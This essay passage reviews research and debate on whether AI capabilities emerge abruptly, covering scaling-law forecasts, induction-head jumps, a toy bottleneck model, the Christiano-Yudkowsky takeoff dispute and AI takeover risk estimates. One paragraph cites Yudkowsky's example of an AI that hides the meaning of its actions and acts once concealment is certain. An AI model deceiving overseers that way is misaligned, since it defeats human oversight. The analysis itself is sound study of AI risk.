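Researchers have since done a fair amount of work on Wei's open question. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author also led the mirage paper, examines why test scores are hard to predict when log-likelihood is so regular. The researchers followed individual questions from 12 multiple-choice benchmarks through five families of models. For about 90 percent of the questions in ARC Challenge, a science benchmark, the log-likelihood of the correct answer rose closely with training computation (a correlation above 0.75). When they divided the correct option's probability by the total for all the options, only 40 percent of questions had a correlation that high. Switching from that measure to the Brier score made almost no difference, and switching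 to accuracy weakened the relationship with computation further.

To predict accuracy on multiple-choice questions, a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a larger model raises the probability of the correct option from 2 to 4 percent, and that of a tempting wrong option from 1 to 5 percent. The log-likelihood of the correct answer has improved, but the model now gets the question wrong. This also weakens the mirage paper's remedy, since the Brier score can smooth a graph without making performance on individual questions any easier to predict.

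Scores on many tasks do not improve smoothly with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relation between loss and score on 18 of them, or 39 percent. On the others, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were too noisy to use, showed no trend or jumped suddenly. That share depends on the experiment, though. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another, even though the two studies shared training data. Some of the irregularity comes from details such as how many answer choices a question has.

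Several methods have small errors on easier problems. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) forecasts accuracy for models with up to 6.7 times more computation, with an average error below 3 points, but fits its curves only to models already at least 5 points above chance. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, with an average error of 1.99 points, compared with 3.56 for a standard curve. The network uses a model's accuracy so far and its losses on individual tokens, but the accuracy so far does not help predict an emergent ability.

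Smooth measures have more clearly succeeded in helping developers choose training data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites DataDecide, a testbed with 25 sets of training text. There, scores based on likelihood made results on five benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable from models trained with a ten-thousandth of the target computation. This answers the commenter who asked what such measures had predicted, but developers can pick the better data without knowing when a model will acquire a skill.

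The most direct attack on that problem leaves the marking alone and makes the test easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues gave weak models help with each problem. In one version, a stronger model that has seen the worked solution influences every token the weak model writes, and the researchers vary the strength of that influence, *H*, from zero upwards. With enough help even a tiny model gets some answers right. They then fit one surface to all the results:

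accuracy ≈ σ(β₁*C* + β₂*H* + β₃).

Here *C* is the logarithm of training computation, the βs are fitted constants and σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. The full version of the formula has an adjustable floor and ceiling. The formula assumes that help can substitute for computation at a fixed rate. The assisted scores determine how steeply accuracy depends on computation, and setting *H* to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

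They tried this on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a family of open models called Delphi. Without hints, every Delphi model trained with fewer than 10²² operations scored between 0.5 and 2 percent, so there was almost no trend to extend. Using only models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations, the method forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ operations to within 3 points of the actual 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve fitted to the scores without hints gave a forecast 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when it included models trained with up to 10²² operations. Across other model families, on GSM8K and two much harder tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

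This is good evidence that a flat line followed by a rise can be predictable, and the dispute over partial credit doesn't apply because answers are still marked right or wrong. It is not quite the blind test that Perez and Nanda's defender had proposed, because the large models already existed and van Adrichem and colleagues chose the shape of their curve after seeing how scores behaved across whole families. They also needed several training runs at most model sizes. With one run per size, the average error on Delphi rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

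Log-likelihood did badly in their other experiment, which ranked seven models with nearly equal scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and seven with nearly equal scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult questions from many fields. Ranking the models by the log-likelihood of the worked solutions scored 0.33 on AIME and −0.05 on Humanity's Last Exam, where 1 is perfect agreement with the true ranking and 0 is chance.

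Gwern's question about hacking is still open. The method needs problems with verified solutions. Van Adrichem and colleagues have only suggested how to extend it to agents, by replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it.

### Jumps within one run

A forecast across model sizes can succeed even if every model learned the skill abruptly, so none of this settles what happens inside a network. Baherwani and colleagues came closer by studying Pythia, where they found that the probability of the correct token rose sharply between two checkpoints. They copied attention patterns from the later checkpoint into the earlier one for the 16 attention heads that made the most difference, and this recovered most of the gain. The model had evidently been missing a specific piece, which it acquired within 1,000 of its 143,000 training steps.

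But they plotted probability rather than its logarithm. A rise from one in a million to one in a thousand would look flat on such a graph, so the log-likelihood could have been climbing for some time. Their artificial tasks avoid this problem because the loss is a log-likelihood. When they trained a one-layer transformer to compute each output bit from three input bits, the loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped sharply. In the drop they examined, two attention heads had jointly learned which three input bits determine one of the output bits.

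*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) reports a jump in log-likelihood in the Pythia models. Howe showed the models random sequences of tokens twice and measured how much better they predicted the second copy. The advantage was 0.02 nats after 1.07 billion tokens of training and 9.7 nats at the next checkpoint Howe examined, after about 2.1 billion. Log-likelihood is the smooth measure that makes other jumps disappear, so at least this jump is in the model. It is the induction bump again, measured on text where only induction helps prediction.

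Howe then asked whether such a jump can be forecast while a model is training. He trained 30 small transformers, identical except for their random starting points, on an artificial language full of repetition. They acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Induction depends on a simpler component, a head that attends to the token just before the current one, and Howe used the appearance of this head to predict the jump. It appeared a median of 975 steps before the jump, and the runs formed it in almost the same order as they jumped (a rank correlation of 0.977). The training loss predicted that order just as well but gave a median of only 50 steps' notice, by which time the jump was already under way. The models also got slightly better at copying before the jump, but the timing of that improvement was unrelated to the timing of the jump.

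The alarm can be false. Howe built a second language in which attending to the previous token is useful in itself, and trained ten models in conditions where they could not learn induction. The alarm went off in all ten. Requiring the slight improvement in copying as well removed every false alarm, and in runs that could learn induction, the combined signal came a median of 1,900 steps ahead. Howe could design both alarms because Olsson and colleagues had already worked out how induction heads form. He limits his claim to small models and to abilities whose early components researchers already know.

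## Whether jumps on single tasks add up to a jump in general capability

Induction, the ability to copy a repeated sequence, is one skill. Even if every skill arrived as abruptly as induction did in Howe's small transformers, general capability would jump only if many skills arrived together. Christiano expects larger combinations of skills to improve more smoothly than single skills. Gwern also thinks that the smooth fall in a language model's loss may be the average of many small jumps. A made-up example shows what happens to such an average when many skills depend on the same thing.

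### A thousand skills

Suppose a test score is the percentage of 1,000 skills a model has, and the model either has each skill or lacks it. The skills appear at points spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale across a 10,000-fold range of training computation, or four orders of magnitude. Each tenth of an order of magnitude then adds 25 skills, or 2.5 points, so the score rises in a straight line on that scale even though every skill appears abruptly. If the points were random instead, most steps would still add between 2 and 3 points.

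Now suppose that 400 of the skills also require another ability, such as remembering things from one day to the next. If the model gains that ability at the very end of the range, it already has everything else it needs for all 400 skills, and its score jumps 40 points at once. If it gains the ability halfway through, it has everything else it needs for only 200, and its score jumps 20 points.

| Orders of magnitude gained | No shared bottleneck | Piece arrives halfway | Piece arrives at the end |
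| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 15% | 15% |
| 2, just before | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 2, just after | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 4, just before | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| 4, just after | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Until the model acquires the missing piece, developers see the total score rise by a steady 1.5 points per step, with no sign of a coming jump. They might notice 400 skills stuck at zero, but skills that are merely difficult would look the same. So the dispute is mostly about how many skills depend on the same missing piece and how long it can stay missing.

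In 2022 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind broke the sharp left turn down into separate claims, and they drew the same distinction between abrupt and simultaneous gains. Their main claim is that capabilities will generalize to many domains. They treat as optional the claims that this will happen in all domains at the same time (claim 1a) and that it will happen in a discrete phase transition (claim 1b). The 40-point jump requires skills to improve both abruptly and simultaneously, whereas a thousand skills could each switch on at a different time, or all improve together over ten years.

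For claim 1a, Krakovna and her colleagues point to item 15 of *AGI Ruin*. For claim 1b, they propose a capability overhang and suggest several missing pieces that might end it. An AI might come to understand that it is an AI in training and use that knowledge in all its planning. It might find a better way to learn from poor data. It might also read an explanation of how to reason step by step in some field, and then get a week's worth of thinking from the computation that used to give it a day's worth. These are possible mechanisms, and the breakdown offers no measurements of how many skills are held back by the lack of any of them. One of its authors later added that a broader fear of AI takeover doesn't depend on either optional claim, only on capabilities generalizing far and people failing to intervene.

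Christiano doubts that a large overhang would last. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his reasoning with a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it opens one, its sales jump from almost nothing to millions overnight. This can happen only to a company that has ignored its profits for years, and AI developers watch theirs closely. Yudkowsky answers that wanting a missing piece is not enough to get it. He points out that the prototypes the Wright brothers built before the Flyer were not aeroplanes that flew 80 percent slower.

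### Feedback

In the example, adding the missing piece only raises the score to what it would have been without the bottleneck. AI that improves AI has no such limit, so both men consider it more important.

Christiano argues that AI will overtake human researchers when its pace is close to theirs. If people need a year to double the abilities of AI systems, AI will take over the work once it can also do it in about a year. To start out doubling its abilities in ten seconds, AI would have to skip every speed in between, though any of them would already be fast enough to overtake people. He still expects rapid progress after that. Once AI has doubled the pace of the whole field, he said in 2021, the next doubling might take six months and the one after that three. If the doublings kept speeding up this way indefinitely, they would all fit within a year. By "gradual" he meant that world output,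 which was doubling about every 25 years, would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

Yudkowsky replied that even in simple models, feedback loops don't produce such gradual change. In a nuclear pile, each generation of neutrons produces the next, and the multiplication factor *k* is the size of one generation divided by the size of the one before. A tiny change in the pile's design can raise *k* from 0.999 to 1.001. Over 10,000 generations, the number of neutrons falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value at the lower factor and grows about 22,000-fold at the higher one. By analogy, he thought AI might go from mediocre to great at improving itself in a month, or possibly an hour.

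However, builders who add material to a pile slowly can tell from the neutron count when they are nearing the threshold. Below it, each neutron that enters leads to 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, counting itself. That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,000 when it is 0.999. AI developers have no such formula, and the closest substitute is a measure of how much AI already speeds up AI research.

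Yudkowsky gave another example that needs no feedback, in which a small gain in ability completely changes an AI's behaviour. An AI that can hide 95 percent of the meaning of its actions has reason to do nothing suspicious, but it has reason to act once it is certain it can hide everything.

Readers of the exchange later argued over it by comparing AI to steam engines. One commenter took Yudkowsky to mean that general AI is like a locomotive missing its pistons. It moves only as fast as people can push it, perhaps 1 km/h, until someone fits the pistons and it accelerates towards 100. In this analogy, Christiano keeps asking when it will travel at 20, which it does only on the way to 100. Another commenter replied that the real history favours Christiano, because the earliest steam engines were wasteful pumps, and a series of inventors improved them for a long time before one could move its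 own weight. The reply in Yudkowsky's defence was that a first version can be poor compared with its successors and still have an enormous effect, as the first nuclear bombs did.

A bad pump still pumps water, but a nuclear bomb that falls just short of a chain reaction does very little. Language models are like the pump in this respect, because they already do paid work. That doesn't rule out a later component that suddenly makes them much more capable, as pistons do for a locomotive.

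A further comment granted that thousands of tasks average out to a smooth curve, but pointed out that designing better AI may be a narrow task and so may improve in bursts. I don't think the 1,000-skill example answers this, because AI design would be worth only a tenth of a point on the test even if how fast the other 999 skills improved came to depend on it.

### Jumps within a model and jumps between designs

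In 2022, LessWrong users debated how much of the disagreement about alignment comes from "continuity assumptions", meaning whether someone expects true discontinuities or only steep but continuous progress. A defender of Soares and Yudkowsky said that both think people will be able to draw smooth curves afterwards, but don't expect those curves to be the ones that matter or anyone to identify them beforehand. The defender also quoted Soares's point about AlphaZero, that the big gains come from new designs on steeper curves.

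The opening post suggests that this amounts to assuming discontinuities at every level, and that it probably makes little difference whether a gain comes from more training, a larger model or a new architecture. It also expects some curves to jump, mostly on measures that nobody cares about.

But the distinction matters a lot for which evidence is relevant. Researchers can test a claim about new designs by looking for a break in the trend across successive frontier models, but not by studying grokking or induction heads.

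### Trends at the frontier

In 2024, companies began to release reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fitted best on three of the measures: Epoch's capabilities index, which pools many benchmarks; an index of mathematics tests; and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. On these measures, reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth, a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, but there was only about a year of earlier data in which to detect a break.

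This looks like a mild case of the shared bottleneck. The measures that sped up tend to cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers and reward correct ones during training. Developers changed several things in the same few months, including how much computation a model spends on each answer, so the cause is uncertain. The steeper trend fits the kind of change Soares described, but a doubling or tripling of the pace is much smaller than the extreme he also imagined, in which a new system surpasses all human knowledge in an afternoon.

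Pooled indices are also a poor test of whether skills move together, because they partly assume it. In Epoch's mathematics index, the probability that model *i* answers question *j* correctly is

σ(*a*ⱼ(*θ*ᵢ − *b*ⱼ)),

where *b*ⱼ is the question's difficulty, *a*ⱼ is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is the S-shaped function from the hint experiments. The single number *θ*ᵢ stands for everything the model can do in mathematics.

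METR's time horizon also reduces a model to one number. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled people on software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5 that was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks roughly that long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon can therefore follow a smooth trend even when models' skills are very uneven.

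The length of tasks AI can complete has been growing faster. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put its doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He saw no very large jumps, despite much bigger training runs. *METR Time Horizons* later estimated growth of about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024.

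The most striking single step came early in 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reports that the horizon rose from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Threefold annual growth would have given a little over 6 hours, and tenfold growth about 8. But the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, which includes both figures. METR now warns that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

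The scale is also uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Successive models that improved steadily would seem to leap as they crossed this easier range. The range can't explain the step from 5 hours to 12, which lies beyond it. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say how big a leap was in capability itself.

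Some of the smoothness may come from how researchers work. *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks* cites batch normalization, a technique that image-recognition networks came to rely on. The paper that introduced it improved the record error rate only from 4.94 to 4.82 percent, probably because its authors stopped tuning once they had beaten the record. A commenter replied that similar incentives will probably still apply just before general AI, when many people will be working on small improvements.

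When a lab keeps models private, a steady climb can look like a leap. On Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, a line through its best models up to Opus 4.6 rises by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, about five months ahead of schedule. Opus 4.7, a weaker model released afterwards, was only 1 point above it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could call Mythos a step change on an otherwise steady trend. With Anthropic's unreleased models included, the graph shows a general acceleration to about 1.9 times the earlier pace.

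That graph is part of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary, capabilities have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's contribution to the research probably accounts for most of the difference. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. If the estimate is right, AI research is close to the first doubling in Christiano's sequence and reached this point through partial speed-ups, as Christiano expected. The estimate gives little indication of whether the following doublings will take months or days.

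### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, but frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

A graph with only those two dates shows a huge discontinuity over calendar time, but companies released several generations of models in the eight months between them. The gain is a jump if those models' scores stay near zero until one release, and a steep slope if they climb step by step. Part of the gain may also come from the setup rather than the models, since Astra scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, almost 30 points more than without it.

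Even a true jump here would be a jump on one benchmark. Over much the same period, METR estimated that general capabilities at Anthropic improved at twice the usual pace, which is fast but much less abrupt than a move from under 1 percent to over 70. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the new models and four others on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

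### Gradual progress and danger

Christiano expects progress to be gradual, but in a lecture in Toronto in November 2026 he said that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). By a takeover he meant a world in which AI systems pursue their own goals and a person trying to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military. He put the risk for the coming year at about 10% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). In his interview with Patel, he argued that laboratories should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

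These forecasts are hard to reconcile with his earlier one about the economy. World output would have to grow by about 19 percent a year, several times its usual rate, to double in four years. If superintelligence arrives within a year or so, output won't have time to double first. Yudkowsky had predicted in 2021 that output would stay close to its trend until the end, because regulation and slow adoption would keep AI's abilities from raising it much.
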